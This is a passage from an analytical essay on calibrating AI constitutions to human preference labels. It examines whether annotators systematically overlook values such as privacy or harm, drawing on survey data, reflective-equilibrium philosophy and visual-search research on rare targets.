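|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI in the country | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| Moral grounding | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| Acceptable to a diverse community | 25 | 10 | 16 |
| Coherence | 25 | 9 | 16 |

Factuality was the most common reason people gave. Everyone who said they valued safety, ethics or fairness preferred the combined constitution. Half of the answers favouring the other constitution mentioned direct responses.

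The advantage disappeared when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time. They agreed with both sets about equally and rated the principles from labels alone somewhat higher for fairness. "Directly answer the user's specific request" had the highest overall score, 4.58 out of 5, compared with 4.18 for the principle about false or harmful information. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. A simpler explanation is that people can see that a list never mentions harm when they compare it with another list, but have no reason to think about what else a constitution should contain when they read a single principle about clear answers.

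The survey shows that people found something missing from the constitution built from labels, but it doesn't show that the HelpSteer2 pairs didn't cover it. The combined constitution added both written reasons and general statements, and the general statements came from different people. Nobody asked the HelpSteer2 annotators whether they would have voted for safety if the pairs had given them the chance.

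Bell and colleagues also trained two copies of Mistral-7B, a small language model, one on each constitution. The copies scored almost the same on standard benchmarks. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the copy trained on the combined constitution scored 62.4% and the other 62.1%. On BBQ, which checks for social stereotypes, they scored 42.3% and 42.7% respectively.

The difference was much larger on 100 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. The researchers coded 11% of the responses from the model with the combined constitution as harmful or violent suggestions, against 37% from the other. Some of their coding looks harsh. One response they coded as harmful misinformation described a rumour about a waterproof Samsung phone and included a warning that it was false. Still, the gap is notable because the prompts used to revise training answers included an instruction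 to refuse unsafe requests for both models. Leaving a principle off the list can evidently change behaviour, even if a general instruction addresses the same issue and benchmark scores hardly change.

### Why topic counts are not coverage

Researchers had already begun to look for missing values in preference data. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) reviewed articles in nine journals, mostly philosophy journals, and then sorted human values into seven groups. Five researchers assigned one group to each of 6,501 texts from Anthropic's preference data. The team used these examples to train RoBERTa, a small language model, to classify the rest of that dataset and two others. When people checked 500 of the classifications, they judged 84% to be correct.

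Justice and rights, which includes privacy, was the smallest group in all three datasets. It accounted for 0.04% of the texts in WebGPT Comparisons, an OpenAI dataset of answers to questions; 0.17% in Alpaca GPT-4, a set of instructions with model-written answers; and 1.76% in Anthropic's data. Texts about seeking information or knowledge made up 66% to 93% of each dataset.

These figures measure what texts are about, which differs from coverage as calibration methods count it. Two equally respectful answers to a question about human rights would both count towards that topic, but a principle about rights would favour neither. The email that leaks a hospital appointment, on the other hand, is about a meeting. Obi and colleagues' classifier assigns each text to only one group, so it would probably put the email under information, even though a privacy principle would cover its pair.

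The figure for Anthropic's data is 1.76% for both the chosen and the rejected responses. The two texts in a pair are identical up to the final reply, and the classifier read only the first 128 tokens, or word fragments, so it must often have read nearly the same text twice. Obi and colleagues used only one answer to each question from the other two datasets, so they could not make the same comparison there. Although 1.76% is a small share, it amounts to about 3,000 pairs in Anthropic's data, enough to estimate agreement quite precisely if the responses differ.

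A later paper, *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026), comes closer to measuring coverage. It took pairs from six preference datasets and had a language model consider each of 66 values in turn. The model estimated the probability that a judge committed to that value would prefer one response, the other, or neither. The average probability, across pairs, that the judge would prefer one of the two responses would be a reasonable estimate of coverage. The purpose was to find training pairs for each value, not to audit the datasets.

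### How much the choice of dataset matters

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured coverage for 40 traits of responses, under the name "relevance". For each pair, the model Gemini-2.5-Flash decided which response showed a trait more, or that the trait did not apply. They combined coverage and agreement into a single figure:

strength = coverage × (2 × agreement − 1)

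This is the ranking score from Inverse Constitutional AI divided by the number of pairs, so it also indicates how well a principle would rank under that method. The table shows two traits in three datasets. MultiPref has labels from both experts and non-experts. The agreement figures are converted from a related statistic.

| Trait | Measure | MultiPref | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
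| More ethical considerations | Coverage | 27% | 19% | 48% |
| | Agreement | 65.5% | 49% | 63.5% |
| | Strength | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.13 |
| Less harmful information | Coverage | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| | Agreement | 66.5% | 33.5% | 68.5% |
| | Strength | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The comparison between MultiPref and PRISM supports the third position. Annotators favoured the less harmful response about equally often in both datasets, but harmfulness came up twice as often in PRISM, which covers more controversial subjects. A rule that drops principles relevant to fewer than 10% of comparisons would therefore remove a principle about harmful information in MultiPref but keep it in PRISM.

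In Chatbot Arena, by contrast, users chose the more harmful response about two-thirds of the time. Harmfulness came up as often there as in MultiPref, so a lack of pairs cannot explain that figure, though different prompts might change it. Arena users write their own prompts, and some may have asked for what the judge considered harmful.

The three datasets have different annotators, prompts and responses, and Findeis and colleagues warn that the same annotators may reward different traits in different contexts. The coverage figures are also less certain than the direction of the votes. Two of the researchers checked the judge by labelling ten traits by hand, though neither trait in the table was among them. They agreed with each other on whether a trait was relevant 82% of the time on average, and when both thought it was, they agreed on which response showed it more 88% of the time.

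### Adding pairs and keeping the annotators

A cleaner comparison would change only the pairs. The earlier dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 100 contain a privacy leak in one response. A researcher could add 1,500 more pairs with a leak in one response, have the same annotators label them, and run the calibration again. Coverage would rise from 1% to about 14%, so the privacy principle would exceed the 10% floor. The table shows three possible results.

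| Annotators' behaviour | Agreement | Net votes before | Net votes after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice 90% of leaks, otherwise choose at random | 95% | +90 | +1,440 |
| Notice 30%, otherwise choose at random | 65% | +30 | +480 |
| Notice 30%, otherwise pick the leaking response 80% of the time | 44% | −12 | −192 |

If the value was lost because too few pairs raised it, the result should resemble the top row. If annotators overlook leaks and find the leaking responses attractive, the extra pairs will only add votes against the principle, as in the bottom row. In the middle row, the principle clears the floor even though annotators still miss most leaks, so the researcher has to check agreement on the added pairs as well as whether the principle survives. Low agreement would count against the third position, but it would not prove that annotators overlooked anything, since they may have seen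 the leaks and not minded.

The researcher should put the privacy principle on the list by hand, in case the language model doesn't propose it. The leaks in the added pairs should be as subtle as those models produce in practice, and the annotators should get no instructions about privacy. Even so, annotators who see a leak in every seventh pair may start to look for them. Rising agreement from the early pairs to the late ones would be a warning sign of this.

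Sampling more responses may not produce the contrast either. Zhang and colleagues found that making a model's word choice more random did not reliably widen the range of values in its answers. The researcher may have to request one response of each kind, as Bhatia and colleagues did.

PRISM already allows a rough version of the test. Its participants rated responses in three kinds of conversation, and Chen and colleagues count 3,103 that were unguided, 2,447 about the participants' values and 2,428 about controversial subjects. After the unguided conversations, participants marked the question about values as not applicable 21% of the time, more often than for any other attribute. A researcher could calibrate the same list of principles on each kind of conversation and compare which principles survive. But the participants chose their own prompts, and someone who has just been asked to discuss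 their values may read the responses more attentively, which would raise the notice rate along with the coverage.

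## By what standard a value counts as overlooked

Even with plenty of suitable pairs, critics and supporters of calibration may disagree over whether annotators missed a privacy leak or saw it and did not mind. *Diverging Preferences* (2024), an analysis of why annotators disagree, allows that an error in a response may be hard to detect or that people may differ over how much it matters. Settling such a dispute requires first deciding whose judgment counts.

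Two examples show why the standard matters. In the first, a user who has mentioned that their friend Sam has depression asks for an email telling a football team that Sam can't play on Saturday. One draft gives the depression as the reason, and the other says only that Sam is unavailable. In the second, a user asks for a chicken curry recipe. One response gives the recipe, and the other adds a paragraph about life on factory farms and suggests chickpeas instead. Annotators choose the draft that mentions the depression and the recipe without the paragraph, and they make the same choices after someone points out the disclosure and the treatment of the chickens. They don't want a lecture with a recipe, and they expect the team to be kinder if it knows about the depression, but Sam would rather the team didn't know.

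| Whose judgment counts | Annotators overlooked a value if ... | Sam's depression | Chicken curry |
|---|---|---|---|
| The annotators | they missed a feature and would choose the other response once someone pointed it out | No | No |
| Experts | people with relevant knowledge would choose the other response because of that value | Yes, if privacy specialists prefer the discreet draft | Depends on which experts |
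| The people affected | those who bear the consequences would choose the other response | Yes, if Sam's wishes decide | No answer, since chickens can't give one |
| The law | the chosen response violates an existing law or right that the other respects | Depends on the country and the sender | No, where eating chicken is legal |
| A moral truth | the other response is in fact better, even if no annotator accepts the reason | Yes, if the disclosure is wrong | Yes, if the harm to chickens is wrong and a recipe should mention it |

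Only the definition in the first row refers to what annotators noticed. An annotator who read every word and thought hard could still have "overlooked" a value under any of the other definitions.

### Asking the annotators again

*VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) applied a version of the first standard to a task about logic rather than preferences. Four annotators decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and explained each label. At least a month later, they judged all the explanations for each item, including their own, without seeing who had written them. A label counted as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own explanation. Of the 500 items, 188 contained an error. That rate is probably higher than usual, because the researchers took the items from a collection that people had already disagreed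 about.

The same data show the difference between correcting annotators and overruling them. Correcting an annotator means replacing a label with the choice the annotator would make after seeing what they missed. Overruling one means replacing or ignoring a choice the annotator stands by. Annotators did not confirm 221 of the 1,933 explanations they had written, and a majority of the other three annotators did not confirm 332. So annotators stood by at least 111 explanations that most of their colleagues did not confirm. A researcher who discarded the labels behind those explanations would be overruling the annotators. That might be justified, but only if the researcher had a reason to trust the colleagues more.

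*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two assumptions behind this choice. The first is that each item has a single true label, which annotators measure with error. The second is that each annotator has their own true label for the item, which they may fail to report because they are tired or distracted. The first standard in the table needs only the second assumption, while expert judgment, law and moral truth usually presuppose a single right answer. The paper offers a statistical test of which assumption fits a dataset better, but a good fit only describes how annotators behave and doesn't settle whose judgment should prevail.

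A changed choice does not always show that the annotator had missed something. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices or being told anything new. They were so inconsistent on pairs where they had called one response only "slightly better" that the researchers excluded such pairs when testing models. Some annotators will therefore switch to the discreet draft by chance, and measuring how many requires a comparison with people who received no new information.

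Others may switch because someone persuaded them. Participants in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026) read comments that pointed out prejudice against disabled people in a text. Their agreement depended on the phrasing and their own values as well as on whether the comment was correct. Argument can help people find the truth. In *Cicero* (2018), structured discussion raised crowd workers' accuracy in a word-association game from 66.7% to 98.8%. But the game had right answers, so the researchers could see that discussion was leading people towards them. Sam's email has no known right answer, and a good argument for openness might sway annotators as much as a good argument for privacy. Whoever points out the disclosure should therefore do so without arguing, as Tamber and colleagues did with their neutral lists.

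Sam's case also shows that the definition doesn't specify which feature annotators must have missed. They may have seen the word "depression" without asking themselves whether Sam would mind. They would then have noticed the disclosure but may have overlooked Sam's likely objection, and some might change their answers after hearing about it. A critic has to specify the feature before asking annotators again, because otherwise any result could support the claim that they overlooked something.

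### Experts, the people affected and the law

An expert may know something annotators don't, such as that a recommended drug is dangerous when combined with another. If annotators would switch after learning this, the expert has supplied a missing fact and the annotators' own judgment still decides. The two standards give different results when annotators accept the facts and still choose the same response. An animal scientist can tell them how broiler chickens live, but that doesn't settle whether a recipe should mention those conditions.

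A 2015 study by Schwitzgebel and Cushman weakens the case for letting experts in ethics overrule annotators on which values count as overlooked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* reports that the order and wording of moral cases influenced the professional philosophers in the study, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. Experts can still point out an argument that annotators had not considered.

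The people affected have a different claim to be heard, because annotators bear none of the consequences. The political philosophers Wolff and de Shalit, whom the encyclopedia discusses, interviewed disadvantaged people and their service providers, and revised their theory of disadvantage in response. A developer could similarly ask people with depression which of the two drafts they would want a friend to send. Their answers would reveal a disagreement with the annotators, but somebody would still have to decide whose wishes matter most. The user wants sympathy for Sam, and the teammates may want to know why they are a player short. Giving Sam the final say amounts to accepting the principle about privacy that is in dispute. Human representatives would have to speak for the chickens, and they would bring their own views about animals.

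Anyone can look up what the law protects, but that is a narrower question than which values annotators overlooked. European data-protection law gives health information special protection but exempts purely personal activities, so it may not cover an email between friends, although it would cover one from Sam's employer. The protection of animals varies even more. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) notes that some societies accept eating dogs or horses while others prohibit it or find it repugnant. Western countries often ban or tightly regulate fur, whereas eating meat is normal there. In some countries, a developer who used the law as the standard would conclude that annotators had overlooked the mink in a fur coat but not the chicken in a curry.

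### When principles and judgments correct each other

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman described a way to justify the rules of logic without giving any one source the final word. He argued that people give up a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to amend. Rules and inferences are justified once people have adjusted them to agree with each other.

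John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in 1971 and called the result reflective equilibrium. People start with considered judgments, which they make when they are well informed and calm and have nothing to gain from the answer, and look for principles that would explain them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, they may revise either. Rawls called even the firmest convictions, such as the injustice of racial discrimination, "provisional fixed points".

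Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, gives an example of a judgment correcting a principle. The principle that whatever the majority wants is just may seem plausible, but it conflicts with the conviction that everyone has a right to freedom of conscience, so Rawls revises the principle. In Sam's case, a principle could instead correct a judgment. An annotator who approves of the disclosure may also believe that people should control who knows about their health, and would be furious if a friend told the team about the annotator's own depression. On reflection, that annotator might keep the principle and withdraw the judgment about Sam.

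Calibration to labels corrects only the principles. None of the methods described earlier lets a well-supported principle change a label, although *OpenRubrics* can drop a contradicted pair. Even what philosophers call narrow reflective equilibrium, which fits principles to people's initial judgments, allows small corrections to those judgments. Rawls favoured a wide version, in which people also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant knowledge from other fields.

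Brophy argues that developers should adopt the wide version, and criticises Constitutional AI for the opposite fault, since its principles can correct a model's answers but stay fixed themselves. This is a little harsh, because Bai and colleagues did reword some principles after seeing how the model behaved. Brophy also counts preference labels among the considered judgments, which seems generous. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked annotators' reading and found that they often left the rejected response unfinished. A choice made without finishing both responses may be right, but it hardly meets Rawls's requirement that the person be well informed.

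A further difficulty is that the labels record other people's judgments. The encyclopedia describes a similar problem for philosophers who test their principles against the public's views. A philosopher can revise the principles but cannot revise the public's judgments on its behalf. Likewise, a developer who reverses the label on Sam's email overrules the annotators, but annotators can correct themselves by reversing it after considering a privacy principle. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a procedure closer to self-correction, in which people who disagree about a case explain their criteria to each other and then write a guideline for similar cases. But judgments people make with a principle in front of them are not independent of it, so they are weaker evidence for it than judgments people made before seeing it.

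Supporters of calibration can reply that authors already supply the missing direction, because they can edit the list. An author who disagrees with deleting a privacy principle can put it back, much as OpenAI rejected some proposed changes to its Model Spec that were based on public rankings. An edit does not always require retraining, either. *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) trains models to reason about whatever principles they receive when they are used. On principles absent from the training data, five models trained this way won between 82.5% and 94.7% of comparisons with ordinary system prompting, which puts the principles in the model's standing instructions.

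This reply works only if the authors can see what calibration removed and can exempt the restored principle from the next round, where calibrating to the same labels would remove it again. Editing the list also leaves the labels unchanged, so a reward model trained directly on them would still favour the draft that mentions Sam's depression. Editing also returns the decision to the authors, whose judgment calibration was supposed to check. They may have good reasons for an edit, but they should give those reasons and not describe the edit as what annotators really wanted unless they have asked the annotators.

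Correction in both directions would not guarantee a good result either. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that people may have no reason to think their starting beliefs are true, and that making those beliefs consistent does not give them one. Defenders answer that wide reflective equilibrium exposes beliefs to outside evidence and argument. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), which turns the method into algorithms for language models, links greater coherence to greater accuracy and truthfulness. This link is encouraging where someone can check the answers, but nobody can check a moral judgment about chickens in the same way.

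### Wrongs that nobody recognises

A group can notice a feature, reflect on it and still be wrong. Jotautaitė and colleagues gave 17 language models 1,003 statements that treat animals as less important because of their species, such as praise for a pigskin jacket. On average, the models classified 86% of the statements as speciesist but only 34% as morally wrong. They condemned the use of animals for fur in 49% of cases and for meat in 28%, roughly in line with Western custom. The gap shows that language models can recognise a statement as speciesist without judging it wrong. If annotators respond in the same way, pointing out the animals will change few labels. Jotautaitė and colleagues treat the low rate of condemnation as a bias, which assumes a moral conclusion that many people who eat meat would reject.

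Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that some accepted practice is probably a serious wrong, without claiming to know which. By a moral catastrophe, Williams means serious wrongdoing on a large scale for which responsibility is widespread. The first argument generalises from history:

1. People can commit serious wrongs while sincerely following their society's morality.
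2. Nearly every other society has done so, for example through slavery, conquest or the oppression of women.
3. We are in much the same position to judge our own values as they were to judge theirs.
4. So we are probably committing serious wrongs that we do not recognise.

Someone who denies that there are moral truths beyond what people believe will reject the first premise. Williams writes for readers who accept such truths, and gives the example of Nazis who sincerely thought they were improving the world but were terribly wrong. A sceptic could accept the weaker claim that later generations will probably condemn something we now accept, but that is only a prediction about what people will believe.

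The second premise relies on judging the past by present values, which may also be mistaken. A reader commenting on *The possibility of an ongoing moral catastrophe*, a blog post about the article, objects that later generations have no "one true reference frame" either. But past societies contradicted one another about slavery and religious persecution, among other things. If there is a moral truth on these questions, those societies cannot all have been right, whether or not our own values are correct.

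The third premise looks weakest, because we may have learned from earlier mistakes. Williams replies that the Romans also thought themselves civilised for abolishing human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. The first generation to get everything right would probably have parents who got nearly everything right, but Williams's own parents grew up when Americans took racial segregation for granted. This is a good reason for modesty, though moral progress could still have left fewer or less severe wrongs.

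The second argument is that small doubts add up. Suppose 15 practices might be catastrophically wrong, such as how we treat animals, prisoners or the very poor, and we are 95% confident that each is acceptable. If the risks are independent, the chance that all 15 are acceptable is 0.95^15, or about 46%, so the chance that at least one is catastrophically wrong is about 54%.

The 54% figure depends heavily on the assumptions. The chance of a catastrophe is only 5% if the 15 practices are either all wrong or all acceptable, and 75% if no two can be wrong at once. If the risks are independent but only 1% each, it is 14%. Williams considers 54% conservative because the full list would be longer, some risks exceed 5%, and some errors exclude each other, such as punishing criminals too harshly and too leniently. These inputs are guesses, so the argument supports taking the possibility seriously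 more than it supports any particular number.

The most direct consequence is that nobody should treat a fixed set of past labels as final. Williams recommends that societies stay flexible, for example by passing laws that expire unless people who have lived under them renew them. The Corwin Amendment is a cautionary example. The United States Congress passed it in 1861 to stop the federal government from ever abolishing slavery, but the states never ratified it. A developer who calibrates every future constitution to the same old labels takes a similar risk on a smaller scale, because people may change their minds after the labels are collected. Keeping the deleted principles and setting a date to reconsider them would make it easier to change course.

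The argument does not show that any particular deleted principle was right. Williams mentions that abortion might be a grave wrong, and also that society might wrongly pressure women to continue unwanted pregnancies. Restoring every principle that might be true would leave the list with contradictory demands. The argument also does not favour authors over annotators, since both usually belong to the same society and may share its blind spots. Discarding past labels is not enough on its own, because new labels from that society could repeat the old mistake.

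The charge that calibration erases overlooked values is easiest to test by the annotators' own standard. The charge fails unless annotators change their choices more often after someone points out a feature they may have overlooked than after someone repeats the question. The test can use expert knowledge as information given to the annotators. Surveys of affected people and comparisons with the law can also give clear results, but if informed annotators still disagree, those results are reasons to overrule them. A critic who appeals to a moral truth that no annotator accepts may be right, but no experiment on annotators could show it. That critic has to defend the moral claim itself, and a developer who acts on it should say openly that the annotators chose otherwise.

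## Whether annotators miss things in a systematic way

Random oversights largely average out as labels accumulate, but systematic ones do not. Oversights are systematic if different annotators tend to miss the same leaks, or if those who miss a leak tend to prefer the draft that contains it.

### Rare targets

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, and varied how often one was present. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. This low-prevalence effect could matter for preference labels because many values are each at stake in only a small share of pairs, like the 1% assumed earlier for privacy leaks.

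Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, looked for the effect among specialists at work. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal screening work of 14 radiologists at a hospital, slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists saw. Nine months later, six of the 14 read all 100 cases, half of which showed cancer, in a single session. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in their normal work and 12% of the same cancers in the session.

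All 15 cancers that the radiologists missed in normal work could be seen. In the later session, all six readers found seven of them, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. But the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers, because the readers in the later session knew they were in a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, though people may also concentrate harder when they know someone is checking their answers. Also, only one radiologist read each inserted case in the clinic, so we can't tell whether a colleague would have missed the same cancer there.

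Misses can be much more common when a target is rarer still. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a game in which players had to spot 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The items presumably differed in how easy they were to recognise, so rarity may not explain the whole gap.

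A searcher can miss more targets by becoming worse at telling them from everything else, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity, or by demanding more evidence before reporting one, which they call a shift in the criterion. For example, a searcher with a sensitivity of 2 and a neutral criterion misses 16% of targets and reports one in 16% of the images that have none. If the criterion rises by half a unit, misses increase to 31% and false alarms fall to 7%, although sensitivity has not changed.

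The low-prevalence effect is mainly a shift in the criterion. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the criterion rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true average is probably smaller, because shifts tended to be larger in less precise studies. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had usable data.

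A shift in annotators' criterion for flagging a response causes systematic misses, unlike lapses in attention. If everyone in a group has come to expect harmless responses, they will all tend to let a borderline case pass.

However, preference annotators may be less prone to the effect than people in laboratory searches. Caruso and colleagues found that the criterion shifted by about one standard deviation more when people learned after every trial whether they were right, because they could learn from this feedback that targets are rare. An annotator choosing between two drafts seldom hears afterwards that one of them contained a leak. In some categorization tasks without feedback, rarity even has the opposite effect, and people start to count borderline cases as members of the rare category. An annotator who rarely sees a real insult might begin to treat mild rudeness as one. The effect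 can also be absent. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found that even novices were no more likely to miss lesions when they were rare, perhaps because the task was fairly easy.

### Saving effort

People who expect to find nothing also stop looking sooner. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, eye-tracking studies attribute more than a third of the cancers radiologists miss to incomplete searches, in which they never look directly at the area around the cancer. An annotator who stops reading at the second paragraph makes the same kind of error. Others may look at the right place while thinking about something else. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives that explanation, based on a study of 60 people searching for rare or common targets.

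Searchers also divide their effort unevenly. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people looked for several targets at once and were better at finding the ones that appeared more often. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for two rare letters, T and O, and added extra trials containing one or the other. Detection of a letter improved more when it appeared in more of the extra trials, and there was little sign that practice with one letter helped with the other. By analogy, being alert to insults may not help annotators spot a privacy leak.

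Most of these searchers knew what they were looking for, whereas preference annotators are often told only to pick the better response. They are more like a radiologist who is checking a scan for pneumonia when it also shows an early tumour, which radiologists call an incidental finding. *The Manifestation of Incidental Findings in Different Experimental Visual Search Paradigms* links such findings to targets that searchers know only as a category, such as "any animal", and reports that these are easier to miss than specific targets. "Anything the user would want to keep private" is such a category.

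Annotators can also save effort by accepting labels that a model has already produced. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers on annotation and found that workers who check a model's labels are more likely to confirm a plausible one than to make the effort to disagree. Omissions are probably harder to correct than wrong entries, because a worker who checks a finished list of a response's faults can reject a wrong entry but has to search the whole response again to find a missing one.

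### Misses that repeat

Whether extra annotators help depends on whether a second look finds what the first one missed. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe, in *Errors in visual search*, tested this by showing people every display twice, with other displays in between. They calculated the share of targets that a person would miss every time:

d = (P₁₂ − P₁ · P₂) / (1 − P₁ − P₂ + P₁₂)

P₁ and P₂ are the shares of targets missed on the first and second showing, and P₁₂ is the share missed both times. Suppose a person misses 20% of the targets on each showing. If the misses are random, the person will miss 4% of the targets both times (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), and d is zero. If the person misses 12% both times, d is 0.08/0.72, or 11%. The person would then miss 11% of the targets however often they appeared, and 10% of the rest by chance on any one showing.

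The task was to find a letter T among many Ls. When the letters were white on plain grey, people missed the same T twice no more often than expected by chance. When the letters varied in brightness and the background was noisy, some misses did repeat, mainly for the faint letters. In a final experiment, a box appeared around every letter, giving no hint which was the T. This reduced the repeated misses, so people could see at least some of these Ts once something drew their attention to them. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* reports a similar pattern. When a display could contain either an easy or a hard target, people missed the same target on both showings 12.8% of the time, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance.

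The same reasoning applies when several people each look once. Suppose three annotators each miss 20% of privacy leaks. If their misses are independent, a developer who collects all three opinions on every pair will catch more than 99% of the leaks. If instead 11% of leaks escape everybody and each annotator misses 10% of the others by chance, each still misses about 20%, but the developer will catch only about 89%.

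An email that names the user's illness in its first line may be like a white letter on a grey background, while a long answer written as if every nurse were a woman is more like a faint letter. If so, extra annotators would catch most of the obvious leaks that others missed, but all of them would tend to miss the subtle assumptions. However, detecting letters on a noisy background is only distantly similar to reading.

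### Crowd workers with a checklist

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) studied this question in text in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*. They collected 900 product descriptions, news summaries and how-to guides, most written by language models of the time. One group of crowd workers checked each text for ten types of error, including repetition, factual errors and harmful content. A separate group rated the overall quality of the same texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then used a lasso, a regression that sets small weights to zero, to estimate how much each type of error lowered the ratings.

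Refusing a reasonable request lowered the ratings most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request had much smaller weights, and four of the ten error types, including harmful content, had a weight of zero. Hosking and colleagues note that these four were also the rarest, each found in less than 1% of the texts, and that they would expect harmful content and bad grammar to affect ratings in general. They do not conclude from the zero weights that people do not care about these errors.

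The arithmetic supports them. In the usual form of the lasso, an error type considered by itself gets a weight above zero only if

f · (1 − f) · D > λ

where f is the share of texts with the error, D is the number of points by which it lowers the average rating, and λ is the penalty, here 0.01. The crowd workers marked factual errors in about 6% of the texts, so a factual error had to lower the rating by only 0.18 points to count. They marked harmful content in about 0.3%, or two or three texts out of 900. Harmful content would have needed to lower the rating by 3.6 points, on a scale with only four points between the best and the worst score. The zero therefore reveals almost nothing about how the raters felt about harm.

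Rarity does not explain the low weight for factual errors, though. Refusals were rarer, so the penalty reduced their weight more, but it was still much higher than the weight for factual errors. Either the raters did not mind factual errors much or they did not notice them.

A second experiment suggests that many people did not notice errors. The researchers had a model generate 1,500 new texts, some under a hidden instruction to sound cautious or assertive. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves. The table leaves out texts in which the model refused to answer.

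| Hidden instruction | Factual errors, crowd workers | Factual errors, researchers | Repetition, crowd workers | Repetition, researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 2.3% | 4.2% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 3.2% | 5.1% |
| Sound assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 1.2% | 10.5% |

The crowd workers found the fewest factual errors in the assertive texts, where the researchers found the most. The workers also reported little repetition in those texts, even though noticing repetition, unlike checking facts, takes no outside knowledge. A confident tone seems to make many readers miss errors, which would make their oversights systematic. Readers also tend to like a confident tone. Assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68, although the researchers caution that people may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

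The researchers' percentages come from small samples. They match 6 of 48 cautious texts, 12 of 59 ordinary ones and 14 of 57 assertive ones, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% amounts to a couple of texts. The gap between 24.6% and the crowd workers' 2.2% is unlikely to be due to chance. But the two columns give rates for whole groups of texts, so some of the errors the crowd workers marked may not be among those the researchers found. The researchers also acknowledge that their judgments are not strictly unbiased.

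The workers had little time to check each pair of texts. They earned 60 pence a pair, and the median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time they had to read both texts, answer seven questions about each and look up any doubtful facts. People who only rated overall quality earned 30 pence a pair, which implies they spent less than a minute and a half on each.

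The workers with the checklist also gave overall ratings, and for almost every type of error, their ratings tracked the errors more closely than those of people who had not seen the checklist. The checklist may have helped them notice errors or persuaded them that errors should count. Either way, the weight people give a value in their ratings depends partly on whether someone has just mentioned it.

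An annotator's first impression of a text can also distort their answers to specific questions about it. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues paired some texts with prompts that the texts did not answer. Workers rightly marked these texts as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, although the facts in a text do not depend on the prompt. Hosking and colleagues suspect that people form a general opinion first and then judge the details to fit it. If so, a developer who asks annotators about privacy and overall quality in one sitting may learn less about privacy than they would expect from asking about it separately.

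The models in the study are long out of date, so its error rates can't be used to estimate what current models get wrong. The difference between hurried and careful readers is more likely to still hold, though newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot or of a different kind.

### Clinicians who choose and score

*Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, used experts instead of crowd workers. It analysed 26,804 comparisons in which clinicians from more than 28 countries chose the better of two model answers to a medical question. For 5,168 of these, the same clinician had also scored both answers from −2 to +2 on safety and other criteria, in enough detail for a full analysis. The table is calculated from the rates in the paper.

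| Criterion | Chosen answer scored higher | Both scored the same | Chosen answer scored lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |

Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that in 46.0% of cases the chosen answer was no more harmless than the other. The two answers tied in 42.0% of cases, and the chosen one scored lower in the other 4.0%. A clinician who finds two answers equally harmless has to choose on other grounds, so a tie is not evidence that anyone overlooked a danger.

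Without the ties, the clinicians chose the more harmless answer 93% of the time and the more accurate one 97% of the time. A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" would therefore have 58% coverage and 93% agreement, so every calibration method that tests agreement would keep it. These figures are in tension with the paper's conclusion that preference is a poor proxy for safety.

The 4.0% does not measure how often clinicians overlooked something either. A clinician who scored the chosen answer lower for harmlessness had noticed the difference, at least while scoring, and apparently cared more about something else, which makes harmlessness an outweighed value in those cases. A clinician who missed a wrong dose, however, would probably score the answer as harmless and also choose it, so the case would count as agreement between score and choice. Someone else would have to check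 the dose to find such cases.

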